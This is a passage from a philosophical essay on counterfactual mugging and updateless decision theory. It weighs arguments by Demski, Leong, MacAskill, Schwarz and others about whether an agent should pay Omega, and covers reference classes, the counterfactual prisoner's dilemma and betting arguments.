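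Demski's more general complaint was that a variant of the refuser's way of testing decision theories would justify any decision procedure. Suppose an evidential agent asks which theory would serve it best in future, where "best" means the highest expected payoff in each situation as the agent will calculate it there. Evidential decision theory wins, because it already tells the agent to maximise that quantity. A causal agent who runs the same test with its own calculation will find that causal decision theory wins. Similarly, someone who judges every act by its worst possible outcome will find that no rule beats choosing the act with the best worst outcome.

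He preferred to ask which theory has the highest expected value as the agent sees things before the situation arises. An updateful agent who asks that question will want its later self to pay Omega. In his comments on MacAskill's critique, Demski argued that this breaks the symmetry between the theories, because causal and evidential agents who could choose a procedure for later problems would often choose functional decision theory over their own, while a functional agent would keep its own.

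The same fact made Nesov's contract worth buying, and it does count against the updateful rule. An updateful agent approves of refusing when it sees tails but disapproves of it beforehand, while an updateless agent approves of paying at both times. But the updateless agent approves of paying on tails only because it still uses the probabilities it had before the toss. Demski himself said that an agent that has become updateless won't change its mind when Omega asks for the money, because it will still regard paying as the act with the highest expected value.

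Constant self-approval is also easy to achieve. An agent could always take the leftmost option and judge every rule by how reliably it picks that option. The agent would always approve of itself, before and after any coin toss, but nobody would take that as a reason to imitate it.

### Who has to persuade whom

Leong did not deny the countercharge. He said he treated focusing on the actual branch as the default because an average person is likely to start there, and he had been looking for an argument strong enough to change that person's mind. He added, "I'll freely admit I haven't provided a first-principles argument" for the default.

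Demski doubted that average people start from the updateful view. He said they think about duty, honour and consistency, which can partly take the place of updateless reasoning. Someone who repays a favour because it is decent may never ask what repaying it will bring. But he granted that the updateful view was a natural place to begin, especially for people who have studied economics or Bayesian decision theory.

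The defender has to persuade people who start from the usual view, but the fact that people usually start there is weak evidence that the view is right.

In his original post, Leong also said that the burden of proof falls on whoever thinks an agent should act as though it had precommitted when it hadn't. Whether he is right depends on what the person who disagrees with them claims. Someone who merely doubts the argument for paying can point out that premise 2 lacks support without offering a theory of their own. Leong argued this way, even though he agreed that the agent should pay. Someone who claims that paying is irrational also has a burden of proof, because they are asserting that heads should count for nothing. Demski's countercharge succeeds against this second person, but it doesn't support premise 2, because showing that an argument for refusing is bad doesn't show that the agent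 should pay.

The agent facing Omega has to hand over the $100 or keep it, even if the debate is unsettled. If neither side has an argument that the other must accept, the refuser's rule is at least easier to apply, though it may still be wrong. A refuser only has to consult its current beliefs, while a payer must first pick an earlier or imagined standpoint, and some of the candidates recommend refusing.

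### Counting payers and refusers

Comparing results won't settle the matter either. If 1,000 payers and 1,000 refusers each face Omega with their own coin, and half of each group see tails, the payers gain $4.95 million in total and the refusers gain nothing. But which group looks more successful depends on the reference class, the set of people we average over.

| Reference class | Average payer | Average refuser |
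|---|---|---|
| Everyone | $4,950 | $0 |
| People who saw heads | $10,000 | $0 |
| People who saw tails | −$100 | $0 |

We can judge a choice made on tails by the first row only if we have already decided that what happened to people who saw heads bears on it, and by the third row only if we have decided that it doesn't, which are the two positions we started with.

The example also depends on each person having a separate coin. If Omega instead tosses one coin for all 2,000 people and it lands tails, the payers hand over a total of $100,000 and nobody receives anything. Payers then do not come out ahead in any group of actual people. Nesov's own case is like this, because he stipulated that the coin lands tails in all but a negligible share of worlds.

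Even with separate coins, a payer who sees tails loses $100 and gets none of the $10,000 that someone else wins. If the payers had agreed beforehand to pool their money, each would leave with $4,950, but Nesov's story contains no such agreement.

Caring about the others doesn't give this payer a reason to pay either. Suppose one payer who sees tails wants the whole group to be rich, and decides at the last moment to keep the $100. Omega predicted each person separately, so if their decisions are independent, the other 999 payers do as well as before, and the group's total rises from $4,950,000 to $4,950,100.

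The answer changes if the payers are exact copies who will all decide alike. If they all refuse, the total would be zero instead of $4.95 million. But a copy who pays for that reason cares about the others and treats its decision as settling theirs. The people who gain are also real, so this case would not show that an agent should count a branch that never happened.

### "Why ain't you rich?"

Philosophers have argued about this kind of evidence for decades in connection with Newcomb's problem. People who take only the closed box tend to leave with far more money than people who take both, so they ask the others: if you're so smart, why ain't you rich? Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. One-boxers then average

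0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000,

and two-boxers average

$1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000.

David Lewis replied for the two-boxers in 1981 that the predictor had decided, before anyone chose, to reward people who would choose irrationally. Two-boxers usually faced an empty closed box, so they did the best they could with the options they had.

This reply also changes the reference class. About 990 of 1,000 one-boxers find the closed box full, compared with about 10 of 1,000 two-boxers. But among only the people whose box was full, two-boxers leave with $1,001,000 and one-boxers with $1,000,000. Two-boxers are also $1,000 ahead among those whose box was empty.

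Ian Wells developed the reply in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019). He argues that one group's greater wealth is evidence of its rationality only if both groups had the same opportunity to get rich, and that in Newcomb's problem they didn't. He then describes a different problem in which, he argues, evidential decision theorists end up poorer than causal ones despite equal opportunities.

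The equal-opportunity test favours the refuser if we apply it to people who have seen tails. They all hear the same request and have the same two options, and those who refuse leave with $100 more than those who pay. People who see heads are not asked for anything, so they make no choice that we could assess. A payer can answer that everyone had an equal opportunity before the toss, and that the refusers wasted theirs by being disposed to refuse. We then have to decide whether to compare opportunities before the toss or after people see the result, which brings back the dispute about the prior standpoint.

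The question "Why ain't you rich?" has more force in Newcomb's problem than it does here, because one-boxers usually do end up with the million. Here, if the coin lands tails, the payer has a harder time answering it than the refuser does.

### Scoring theories by payoff

Defenders of functional decision theory argue for it largely by claiming that its followers get more utility. Schwarz replied in 2018 that this depends on how we measure success. Among people already facing a blackmailer's demand, those who follow causal decision theory do much better. If we also count how often people receive such demands, those who follow functional decision theory may do better, because blackmailers tend to leave them alone.

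A reader of Schwarz's post argued that we should discount the first comparison because a functional agent would rarely or never be in the situation where it does worse. It would never face a demand from a blackmailer who makes no mistakes, and would rarely face one from a blackmailer who makes occasional mistakes. Schwarz replied that he had meant fallible predictors all along, and that average success across a population was not an adequate test. He preferred to compare how well the theories do in many different problems, ignoring how the agent got into each one, but admitted that he couldn't prove this test was better.

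Even if the reader's argument about blackmail is sound, it doesn't help defend paying in counterfactual mugging. An agent's policy affects how likely it is to meet a blackmailer, but not how Omega's coin lands. Payers see tails as often as refusers do, so we can't dismiss the losing situation as impossible or rare.

MacAskill thought that the claim about utility conflated several claims. Its defenders sometimes mean that the theory's followers do better over a lifetime, sometimes that they would do better on average if they faced the same problem repeatedly, and sometimes that they do better across worlds other than the one they are in. He thought the most common version was about which procedure an agent would do best to run. But causal and evidential decision theory are accounts of which *acts* are right, so showing that some other procedure does well doesn't refute them. Similarly, a chess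 player wins by checkmating the opponent's king, but may do best by following rules of thumb about when to bring out the queen.

The most profitable procedure also depends on the world. MacAskill would hope that his child followed some other theory if people burned functional decision theorists at the stake. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) makes the same point by imagining a government that tortures anyone who believes functional decision theory. A commenter replied that we can invent a world like that for any theory, which is why defenders call such problems unfair. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* adds that for every being who gives $1 million only to causal decision theorists, we can imagine another who gives it only to functional ones.

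It is reasonable to exclude problems that reward people for the theory they hold, but the boundary is hard to draw. Schwarz describes a man deciding whether to have children. He knows they would make him miserable, but he has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. Under that theory he should have children, because he probably wouldn't exist if it recommended against them. A causal decision theorist in his position stays childless and is happier. Heighn, in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3*, calls the comparison unfair, because making the father a functional decision theorist puts followers of that theory at a disadvantage just for following it. Heighn's opponent, omnizoid, answers that those followers could do better by following causal decision theory. Heighn replies that the man can't choose his theory, only whether to have children.

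Defenders count a problem as fair if the outcome depends only on what the agent does and what it *would* do in that problem. Counterfactual mugging passes that test because Omega's reward depends on what the agent would do on tails. Schwarz thought that any reading of "fair" on which functional agents reliably do better would be tailored to their theory. A refuser could instead require that the outcome depend only on what the agent actually does, which would make counterfactual mugging unfair. So we can't use the list of fair problems to decide between defenders and refusers until we know whether unperformed acts in other branches should affect the score.

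In his reply to MacAskill, Demski made the claim about utility more precise: updateless decision theory "gets the most utility" in the sense that its policy has the highest expected value according to its own prior. He thought this notion was perfectly clear for single-player problems. He also proposed a rule for choosing the prior. Anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind a reliable way of putting agents into it, and we should score agents on how they do across that whole procedure. In Nesov's case, the procedure includes the coin toss, so the score includes how agents do when the coin lands heads.

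This answers the charge of vagueness and stops critics from inventing situations that no agent could reach. It also settles the reference class, but it does so by choosing the first row of the table. A refuser can agree that tossing a coin produces the agents who see tails and still ask only about those agents.

MacAskill suggested that we could have both answers. On his global expected utility theory, we evaluate acts, dispositions, rules and anything else separately, each by its expected utility. Defecting against another player might then be the right act even though the right sort of person to be is someone who cooperates. In Omega's case, we could then say that refusing is the right act on tails while being a payer is the right disposition. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* objects that this approach fails if the agent first hears of the deal after a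 deterministic coin has landed. Once the agent knows the coin landed tails, an updateful evaluation leaves out heads even when we are evaluating a disposition. The objection seems right, and it shows that assessing agents instead of acts doesn't settle which beliefs to assess them by.

### The reply that the agent doesn't know it is on tails

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) makes a different argument against MacAskill, denying that the agent in Bomb knows its situation. The predictor made her forecast by simulating the agent. If the simulated agent sees the same bomb and note, an agent who sees them can't tell whether it is the real one.

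The post compares counterfactual mugging with a case called Identical Rooms. Omega tosses a fair coin and puts you to sleep in one of two identical white rooms, depending on the result. When you wake, you can take a box that contains $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. Taking the box is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

The post argues that it makes no sense for Nesov's agent to ask what it should do given that the coin landed tails, because the agent doesn't know that it did. If the coin landed heads, Omega simulates the agent being told that it landed tails, so hearing this doesn't reveal which branch the agent is in.

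If that is right, heads is still an open possibility, and an updateful agent may have a reason to pay. But this reply avoids the circularity by changing what the agent knows. Premise 2 is then unnecessary, because the agent is averaging only over the possibilities its evidence leaves open.

The 2025 reply also works only if the predictor runs a simulation that the agent might be. One commenter asked what would happen if the predictor carefully analysed the agent's brain instead. It seemed to the commenter that functional decision theory would still recommend Left, even though the agent would have no particular reason to suspect that it was a simulation. Another commenter said that the theory doesn't require agents to reason about simulations at all. If so, the reply can't be a general defence of the theory's verdicts. Nesov says only that Omega can work out what the agent would do.

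### Whether updating beliefs depends on the prior

MacAskill had another objection to scoring choices by the prior. Suppose you expected to prefer an avocado sandwich to a hummus one, but then tasted both and preferred the hummus. He argued that avocado has the higher expected utility by your prior, yet you should obviously choose hummus.

Demski answered that this confuses an act with a policy. Say you were 70 per cent sure beforehand that you would prefer avocado to hummus. A policy of eating avocado whatever you learn gives you the sandwich you prefer 70 per cent of the time, while a policy of eating whichever you turn out to like gives it to you every time. So choosing by your prior means eating hummus if you find that you prefer it. Demski said that choosing by the prior is equivalent to updating in problems like this one, but not in problems like Bomb.

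Hilary Greaves and David Wallace made a similar argument about belief in *Justifying Conditionalization* (2006). Conditionalization is the standard Bayesian way of updating, in which a claim's new probability is its old probability given the evidence. Greaves and Wallace showed that, under certain conditions on how we measure accuracy, an agent who expects to receive evidence will judge beforehand that conditionalizing on it has the highest expected accuracy of any plan. This matters because the refuser's calculation depends on updating. If the best reason to update is that it has the highest expected accuracy according to the prior, the refuser may rely on the prior standpoint more than they admit.

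An example shows how the result works. Someone will roll a fair die and tell you whether the number is even, and you must then state a probability that it is a six. Score yourself by the squared penalty that Bob faced in the card game, so that a probability p costs (1 − p)² if the number is a six and p² if it isn't. Let a be the probability you will state if you hear "even" and b the one you will state if you hear "odd". Your expected penalty before the roll is

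½ × [⅓(1 − a)² + ⅔a²] + ½ × b².

The best plan sets a to one third and b to 0, as conditionalization requires. Its expected penalty is about 0.11, compared with about 0.14 for saying one sixth whatever you hear. The problem is separable because a and b appear in different terms. After you hear "even" and update, you will want to minimise the expression in brackets, and one third is still the best answer.

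A refuser can point to this agreement and say that they never follow the prior over their present judgement. They update because updating looks best now, and it is no surprise that it looked best earlier too. If the coin lands tails, the prior and present assessments of paying differ, and the refuser goes by the present one.

But the later assessment already uses updated probabilities. Suppose you hear "even" and keep your probability of a six at one sixth. One sixth is then the answer with the lowest expected penalty by your calculation, because under this scoring rule any probability minimizes the expected penalty calculated from it. The rule made Bob honest for the same reason. So the later assessment favors whatever beliefs the agent happens to have, and only the earlier one gives someone who doesn't already update a reason to do so. A refuser who relies entirely on Greaves and Wallace's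 result therefore does give the prior standpoint some authority.

But the refuser need not grant the prior the authority that premise 2 requires. Before the roll, the prior is what the agent believes, and using it then is no more controversial than buying insurance. The theorem shows which plan the agent should make. Showing that the agent should still follow that plan after hearing the evidence takes a further step, as it did when Demski argued from the plan to the act.

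To test how much authority people really give the prior, we can make accuracy in one branch depend on what the agent would believe in another. Suppose Omega tosses a coin and always shows the agent how it landed. On heads, Omega also asks ten yes-or-no questions that the agent can only guess at. It supplies the answers beforehand, but only if it predicted that the agent would still give heads a probability of one half after seeing *tails*. An agent who updates on tails has a penalty of 0 there and 10 × ¼ = 2.5 on heads, for a prior average of 1.25. An agent who ignores the coin on tails has a penalty of ¼ there and 0 on heads, for a prior average of 0.125.

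By prior expected accuracy, then, the agent should remain undecided about how the coin landed even when it sees tails. Most people would say instead that the agent should believe the coin landed tails because it can see the coin, whatever plan would have scored best beforehand. A refuser who says this no longer needs Greaves and Wallace's result, and does not concede that beliefs should be judged from the prior.

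An updateless agent who hands Omega $100 believes as firmly as the refuser does that the coin landed tails. To justify keeping the money, the refuser also needs the premise that an agent should choose by its updated probabilities.

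## An argument that needs no average: the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

In counterfactual mugging, payers end up richer than refusers only if the coin lands heads. In December 2019 Leong and cousin_it each thought of a case in which payers end up richer whichever way the coin lands.

The idea came up in the discussion of Leong's question about why anyone should pay. Leong had described an agent that cares about its other possible selves only while, for all it knows, it might be one of them, and he challenged readers to say what was wrong with it. Cousin_it answered with a mugging that works the same way whether the coin lands heads or tails. Leong replied that he had thought of the same argument that morning, and he wrote it up a few days later as the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. LessWrong's entry on counterfactual mugging credits them both.

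### A mugging on both sides of the coin

Omega tosses a coin and tells the agent how it landed. Whichever way that is, Omega asks for $100. It also gives the agent $10,000 if it predicted that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. The agent might see either result, so it has four possible policies:

| Policy | Payoff on heads | Payoff on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 |
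| Pay only on heads | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay only on tails | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

Always paying beats never paying by $9,900 whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the comparison doesn't depend on how we weight the branches. Even someone who counts only the actual branch can agree that people who always pay have more money in it than people who never pay.

We do need weights to show that always paying is the best of the four. Someone who pays only on heads gets $10,000 if the coin lands tails, which is $100 more than someone who always pays. If heads has probability p, paying only on heads averages

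(1 − p) × $10,000 − p × $100 = $10,000 − $10,100p,

which is more than $9,900 when p is below 1/101. So always paying has the best average unless one side of the coin has less than about a 1 per cent chance. Without weights, we can conclude only that never paying is a bad policy. That is enough for Leong, because never paying is what he expects a refuser to do.

Cousin_it could not think of any situation in which the refuser does better for certain. The reason is that an updateless agent, by definition, picks the policy with the highest prior average. If another policy paid more in every branch, it would have a higher prior average whatever the probabilities, and the agent would have picked it instead. An updateless agent that understands its problem therefore can't do worse in every branch than it would have under another policy, as long as nobody rewards agents for the theory they hold.

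The same case looks different to an agent that has just seen tails. Its prize depends on what it would have done on heads, and it can consider each possibility in turn:

| Act on tails | If it would have paid on heads | If it would have refused on heads |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $9,900 | −$100 |
| Refuse | $10,000 | $0 |

Refusing is $100 better in both columns. The same is true on heads, so an agent that reasons this way never pays and gets nothing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but if both inform, both serve longer than if neither had. This case has the same structure, except that the two "prisoners" are the same agent after heads and after tails, and only one of those results happens.

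### What Leong takes the case to show

Leong argues against the rule that an agent should consider only branches consistent with what it knows, which is the refuser's reason for ignoring heads. An agent might follow this rule because it cares only about money in its own branch. But Leong argues that the agent then ends up with less money there, so ignoring counterfactuals can leave you worse off "even if you only care about your particular branch".

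He concludes that we should evaluate whole policies rather than individual acts. He thinks that once we do, the symmetry of a fair coin makes paying the natural choice in the original counterfactual mugging too, given a reasonable attitude to risk. He admits that the new case does not fully justify averaging over branches, but he sees no principled intermediate position. He finds it "an unprincipled fudge" to count other branches only in situations like a prisoner's dilemma.

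This argument avoids the fault that Leong found in Demski's appeal to the average. It assumes only that a rule is defective if its followers are certain to end up with less in the actual branch than followers of some other rule. A refuser can accept that without already having decided to count the payoff in the heads branch. The argument also covers an agent who first hears of the arrangement after the toss, since that agent is still $9,900 richer for being a payer.

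### Whether the agent's two choices are linked

A reader in the 2019 thread suggested another reason for paying. An agent that has seen tails can expect that it would have reasoned the same way on heads. If it pays now, it would probably have paid then, and Omega will have predicted that. So an agent that pays can expect to come out $9,900 ahead, while one that refuses can expect nothing. Leong replied that the two choices are made after different observations, so they aren't necessarily linked.

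A commenter on Leong's write-up took the objection further. They would pay in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma but refuse in counterfactual mugging, and saw no inconsistency, because paying earns $10,000 in the real world only in the first case. The agent pays to benefit its actual self, so it needn't care about its counterfactual self.

The commenter thought the case was equivalent to Newcomb's problem, and the two match closely. The $10,000 corresponds to the money in the closed box, and the $100 to the smaller sum a one-boxer leaves behind. Lewis had already argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that an ordinary prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner. Lewis thought informing was the rational choice. Someone who agrees with him can also refuse to pay here, and say that payers leave richer only because Omega had more money waiting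 for them. But a one-boxer can pay without giving any weight to a branch that didn't happen.

The link between the two choices can be very weak. Suppose that if the agent pays on tails, there is a probability a that it would have paid on heads, and if it refuses on tails, that probability is b. Paying is then worth

$10,000a − $100,

and refusing is worth $10,000b. Paying is better whenever a exceeds b by more than one percentage point.

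This sum is updateful because it uses the agent's beliefs after seeing tails. The agent knows how the coin landed but not what Omega predicted, and the prediction is a fact about the actual branch. So the LessWrong entry's claim that an updateful agent receives nothing doesn't hold for updateful agents who reason like this. Demski made the same correction to Leong in a later discussion, saying that an agent that uses causal decision theory gets nothing, but one that uses evidential decision theory gets $9,900 either way if it thinks its choices are closely enough linked. Leong accepted the point.

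Leong had tried to state the refuser's rule precisely in his exchange with the first commenter. In his version, if an agent knows a fact before it decides, that fact must hold in every alternative it considers. An agent that has seen tails can then consider only alternatives in which the coin landed tails. But Leong noticed that this rule doesn't determine what the agent would have done on heads. To derive a refusal, he also had to assume independence, meaning that the agent's act on heads stays the same whatever it considers doing on tails.

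The commenter objected to both parts. Some facts that an agent knows depend on its decision. In Parfit's hitchhiker, another standard case, a driver who can predict people's choices will rescue a stranded traveller only if the traveller will pay on reaching town. A traveller who has reached town knows that the driver picked him up, but the driver would have left him behind if the traveller were going to refuse to pay. In counterfactual mugging, by contrast, an agent can refuse on tails without contradicting anything it knows.

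As for independence, the commenter imagined exact copies playing a prisoner's dilemma in separate rooms, one with green walls and one with blue. We would still expect both to cooperate or both to inform, because the colour of the walls is irrelevant to the decision. The result of the coin flip seems just as irrelevant to whether an agent should give up $100 for the sake of $10,000.

Leong himself relied on the link when he answered another critic, a LessWrong author who thought an agent that saw heads could refuse to pay and still collect the full $10,000, as long as it would have paid on tails. Leong replied that an agent who acts updatefully on heads must also do so on tails, so it would get nothing. That is plausible, but it means the agent's choice on heads is good evidence of its choice on tails, and an agent that knows this has a selfish reason to pay.

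Another reader described an agent that could get the $10,000 without actually paying. If the coin is deterministic, the branch where it lands the other way may have to contain something physically odd, such as a coin that gains spin from nowhere. An agent that could detect this would know when it was in the imagined branch and could pay only there. Leong answered that Omega can toss the coin where the agent can't see it.

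### Asking for $200 on tails

After more thought, Leong told the first commenter that the objection was correct. An agent may well know that it will make the same choice on heads and tails without yet knowing which choice. It can then reasonably treat Omega's prediction as depending on what it does. Leong proposed fixing the case by making the two sides unequal.

In the new version, Omega asks for $100 on heads and $200 on tails. Always paying yields $9,900 on heads and $9,800 on tails, and never paying still yields nothing. An agent could now consistently pay one request and refuse the other, perhaps because it never hands over more than $150. Leong suspected that such an agent would have to compare whole strategies, since it can no longer infer that it would pay on tails from the fact that it would pay on heads.

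I don't think this fix makes much difference. An agent that sees tails should still pay for selfish reasons if paying raises the probability that it would have paid on heads by more than two percentage points. Paying very probably does, because an agent willing to give up $200 for this prize would hardly refuse to give up $100 for it.

Making the two sides even less alike would further weaken the link between the agent's choices, but it would also weaken the argument. Leong's case counts against a rule only if an agent that follows the rule on both sides does badly, and following one rule on both sides itself links the choices. If a die instead settled what the agent would do on heads, paying on tails would give the agent no evidence about Omega's prediction, and the agent would be $200 better off refusing.

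### The prediction in the envelope

Leong later revised the case in *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*. He was prompted by a remark from Scott Garrabrant, who thinks every argument for expected utility assumes that people who observe something stop caring about the worlds in which they observed something else. Leong wanted a case in which making this assumption would obviously leave people worse off.

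Omega tosses a coin, predicts what the agent would do if it had landed the other way, and seals the prediction in an envelope. It then tells the agent the result and the rules, and asks for $1. After the agent decides, Omega opens the envelope. If Omega predicted that the agent would refuse, it does $1 million of damage to the agent. An agent that always pays loses $1 and one that never pays loses $1 million, however the coin lands.

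One reader said they would refuse, reasoning that the punishment always depended on another self who doesn't exist, so nobody would ever suffer it. Someone else replied that Omega had already made its prediction, and that the reader's way of deciding had produced both the prediction and the refusal. Since the reader had said they would refuse, they should expect to be punished. The reader then wondered whether they had misunderstood the problem.

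The answer is good, but it gives the reader a reason to worry about an envelope in the actual branch, not a reason to care about the other branch for its own sake. Nesov's agent has no such envelope, because once the coin has landed tails it gets no reward, regardless of what Omega predicted.

Another reader pointed out that Omega now threatens the agent, whereas in the earlier version it offered a reward. That matters to people who refuse to give in to threats on the grounds that giving in would invite more. Leong replied that we should assume that nobody will find out what the agent did, that Omega can't be deterred, and that it won't repeat the threat.

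### Cases in which every branch gains

Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes two kinds of case. In an *all-upside* case, choosing updatelessly makes the agent better off in the situation it is in. In a *mixed-upside* case, the gain goes to other possible selves that the agent no longer believes in, so the agent does worse in one branch to do better in another. The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma is all-upside, as Leong himself says, and counterfactual mugging is mixed-upside.

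Demski's own example of an all-upside case is Agent Simulates Predictor. It resembles Newcomb's problem, except that the agent has enough computing power to work out what the predictor will do. If the agent uses that knowledge to justify taking both boxes, a predictor that expects this will leave the closed box empty. The agent does better if it chooses as it would have without that knowledge.

Demski says that in all-upside cases the agent faces no trade-off and only has to recognise the better strategy. In mixed-upside cases, he calls the claim that updateless choice has a higher expected value "quite subjective", because it depends entirely on the prior. He thinks the two kinds of case might need different methods, and notes that researchers can build decision theories that handle the all-upside cases without requiring the agent to pay in the mixed ones.

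A commenter doubted that the gains in an all-upside case go to the agent making the decision. In Agent Simulates Predictor, choosing differently may ensure that the agent's present situation never arises, so the gains again go to a different self. Demski replied that we can also think of both cases as commitments that rule out possible worlds. Ruling out worlds through an all-upside commitment is definitely an improvement, while doing so through a mixed-upside one is a gamble.

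Demski's distinction gives the refuser a principled way to pay in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma and still refuse in counterfactual mugging. An updateful evidential agent will do both if it thinks its choices are linked. Someone who wants to judge policies could instead reject any policy that another beats in every branch. This rule excludes never paying in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, but it permits either paying or refusing in counterfactual mugging, because each policy does better in one branch.

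A commenter sketched yet another intermediate position, in which the agent gives full weight to its own branch and smaller weights to possibilities that it has left behind. If an agent on tails gave heads a weight of w, it would pay Omega when

$10,000w > $100,

or whenever w was above 0.01. The commenter wasn't arguing for this view, only showing that one could hold it.

Leong conceded that paying in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma doesn't commit anyone to paying in counterfactual mugging. He still thought it made the case for paying much more compelling by defeating the strongest objection to it. Demski was less convinced, even though he favours paying. He expected that someone who pays only in the new case would say they do so because the strategy is guaranteed to be better in their own branch, and such a person has not been given a reason to look at other branches. (He said this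 in response to Leong's attempt to extend the argument to a coin replaced by a digit of pi.)

So the case refutes the position of a refuser who treats the act in the other branch as fixed and thinks a decision rule should leave its followers richer in the actual branch. But a refuser who expects their choices in the two branches to be linked can agree with Leong about the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma and still keep the $100 in Nesov's case.

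### Betting on Omega's coin

Cousin_it had a second argument, which leaves Omega's original offer unchanged but lets the agent bet on the coin before the toss. Suppose that bets are available at even odds, and that a payer stakes $5,050 on tails. If the coin lands heads, the payer receives $10,000 from Omega and loses the bet, ending with

$10,000 − $5,050 = $4,950.

If it lands tails, the payer wins the bet and pays Omega, ending with

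$5,050 − $100 = $4,950.

A refuser who makes no bet gets nothing in either branch. Any bet on tails of more than $100 and less than $10,000 leaves the payer ahead in both branches.

The refuser can bet too, but it doesn't help. Let X be the amount the refuser bets on heads, with a negative number meaning a bet on tails. The payer can answer with a bet of X − $5,050:

| Agent | Total on heads | Total on tails |
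|---|---|---|
| Refuser who bets X on heads | X | −X |
| Payer who bets X − $5,050 on heads | X + $4,950 | −X + $4,950 |

Whatever X is, the payer ends up $4,950 ahead in both branches. No refuser can end up ahead of a payer in both branches. If the payer bets Y on heads, the payer's lead is $10,000 + Y − X on heads and X − Y − $100 on tails. These leads add up to $9,900, so at least one must be positive.

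The argument compares actual winnings within each branch, so it doesn't assume that an agent on tails should count heads. But the prior probabilities have not disappeared altogether, because the odds do their work. Suppose a ticket that pays $1 on heads costs q dollars. A payer who sells 10,100 of these tickets will end up with

$10,100q − $100

whichever way the coin lands. At a price of 50 cents that is $4,950, the same as the prior average, and at a price below about one cent the payer loses money. An agent can look up this price without deciding what it ought to care about, which makes it more use against a refuser than an imagined probability.

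Leong objected that the agent in counterfactual mugging doesn't know beforehand that Omega might ask for money. If it did, it could precommit. To pick the right bet, the agent has to know Omega's terms, expect to pay, and find someone willing to bet at even odds before the result is known. The argument therefore applies only if the agent was really in that position before learning the result. The defender doesn't have to choose an imagined prior standpoint, but the argument doesn't cover Nesov's agent, who learns of the deal and the result together.

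Even an agent that placed the bet must still choose whether to pay when the coin lands tails. It has won $5,050, and Omega is asking for $100. It leaves with $4,950 if it pays and $5,050 if it refuses. Either way, it is richer than a refuser who never bet because it won the bet.

The bet strengthens McClennen's case for resolute choice, which had less force against a refuser who loses out only on heads. Once bets are available, a refuser who hears of the deal in time but can't bind itself also faces a sure loss, because however it bets, some payer ends up $4,950 richer in the same branch. The refuser can't dismiss that loss as merely counterfactual. A resolute agent avoids it by placing the bet and then paying as planned.

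## Reasons to count the other branch that do not rest on the average

A defender of paying can't support premise 2 by pointing to the size of the prior average, but they might have some other reason to give weight to heads. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) looks for such reasons for someone who doesn't already follow updateless decision theory (UDT) but wants "non-tautological grounds" for acting as if they did.

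One of the post's four motives is the broad commitment to do whatever one would have wanted to commit to. Another is concern for what happens in worlds other than one's own. The third is the suspicion that one is a simulation Omega is running, and the last is dissatisfaction with every rival theory. The first three lead to paying in different circumstances:

| Motive | Agent with no chance to prepare | Agent using causal decision theory | Mugging over a digit of pi |
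|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier commitment | Refuses | Pays if it committed before the prediction | Can pay if it didn't know the digit when it committed |
| Concern for other worlds | Pays if it is confident enough that the other world exists | Refuses | Refuses unless it cares about impossible worlds |
| Suspicion of being simulated | Can pay | Can pay | Unclear |

Nesov's agent never had a chance to commit, so the first row doesn't help it.

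### Caring about the agent on heads

Suppose an agent that sees tails wants the version of itself on heads to be rich. It pays even though it knows how the coin landed, because it values that outcome more than $100. It must also think that its choice on tails determines what would have happened on heads. A causal agent does not think this, so it refuses to pay however much it cares about the other version.

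Leong asked why anyone should care about counterfactual selves, who aren't real. Even if they were real, he said, we can imagine an agent who doesn't care about them, just as we can imagine one who likes being hit on the head with a hammer. A reader replied that there is an argument for caring about them, but that nobody could derive it from the assumption that the agent doesn't care. That may be true, but it gives an agent who doesn't care no reason to start.

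Demski compared giving up a hand on tails to giving one up to save someone who would risk great harm for you because they trust you to do the same. Many people would make that sacrifice, but the other person exists. Leong answered that the argument doesn't work on agents who are selfish towards their counterfactual selves.

Decision theory normally takes an agent's goals as given, so it would not require an agent to care about the other branch. Many people make an exception for one's own future, and would call someone irrational for not caring about agony next year as long as today is pleasant. That exception may not extend to the other branch, because next year's sufferer will exist, whereas the agent on tails knows that nobody will receive the $10,000.

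Another argument involves a selfish agent who is about to be copied. One copy will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two for the other copy. Before the copying, the agent wants the chooser to give the other copy two units, because both copies will be its successors. But a chooser that is still selfish will take the one unit for itself, so the agent has a reason to make itself less selfish before it is copied. However, this reason comes from the earlier standpoint, as did the reason to buy Nesov's contract, and here both copies are real.

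Dai made a related point in the comments on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024), DiGiovanni's defence of updateful evidential decision theory. He argued that agents who foresee such conflicts will make themselves updateless and give up values that single them out, so he expected most decision-makers to end up that way. He found it strange that updating could be correct if almost nobody did it. DiGiovanni replied that, unlike him, the others had predecessors who bound them to be updateless, and added, "I simply don't care about counterfactual worlds".

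Even an agent that has the concern may not choose as an updateless agent would. Suppose the coin had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads. The prior average for paying is then

0.001 × $10,000 − 0.999 × $100 = −$89.90,

so an updateless agent refuses. But an agent on tails that values its heads self's money as much as its own will gladly give up $100 for the other's $10,000. To agree with the updateless agent in every such case, it would have to value a dollar on heads at the prior probability of heads divided by that of tails, which here is 1/999 of a dollar on tails.

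An agent might happen to have exactly those values. But if it adopts them *because* the prior average uses those weights, it has only restated premise 2 as a preference. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* itself calls preferences about counterfactual worlds "one description of what it means to be updateless". An agent that already cares about those worlds can replace the prior average with an ordinary calculation about how to get what it wants, but Nesov's agent wants only its own money.

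Someone who isn't sure whether heads should count might pay as a precaution. Leong mentioned that a 1 in 50 chance of being wrong to refuse would be enough. If paying is worth $4,950 with that probability and −$100 otherwise, its expected value is

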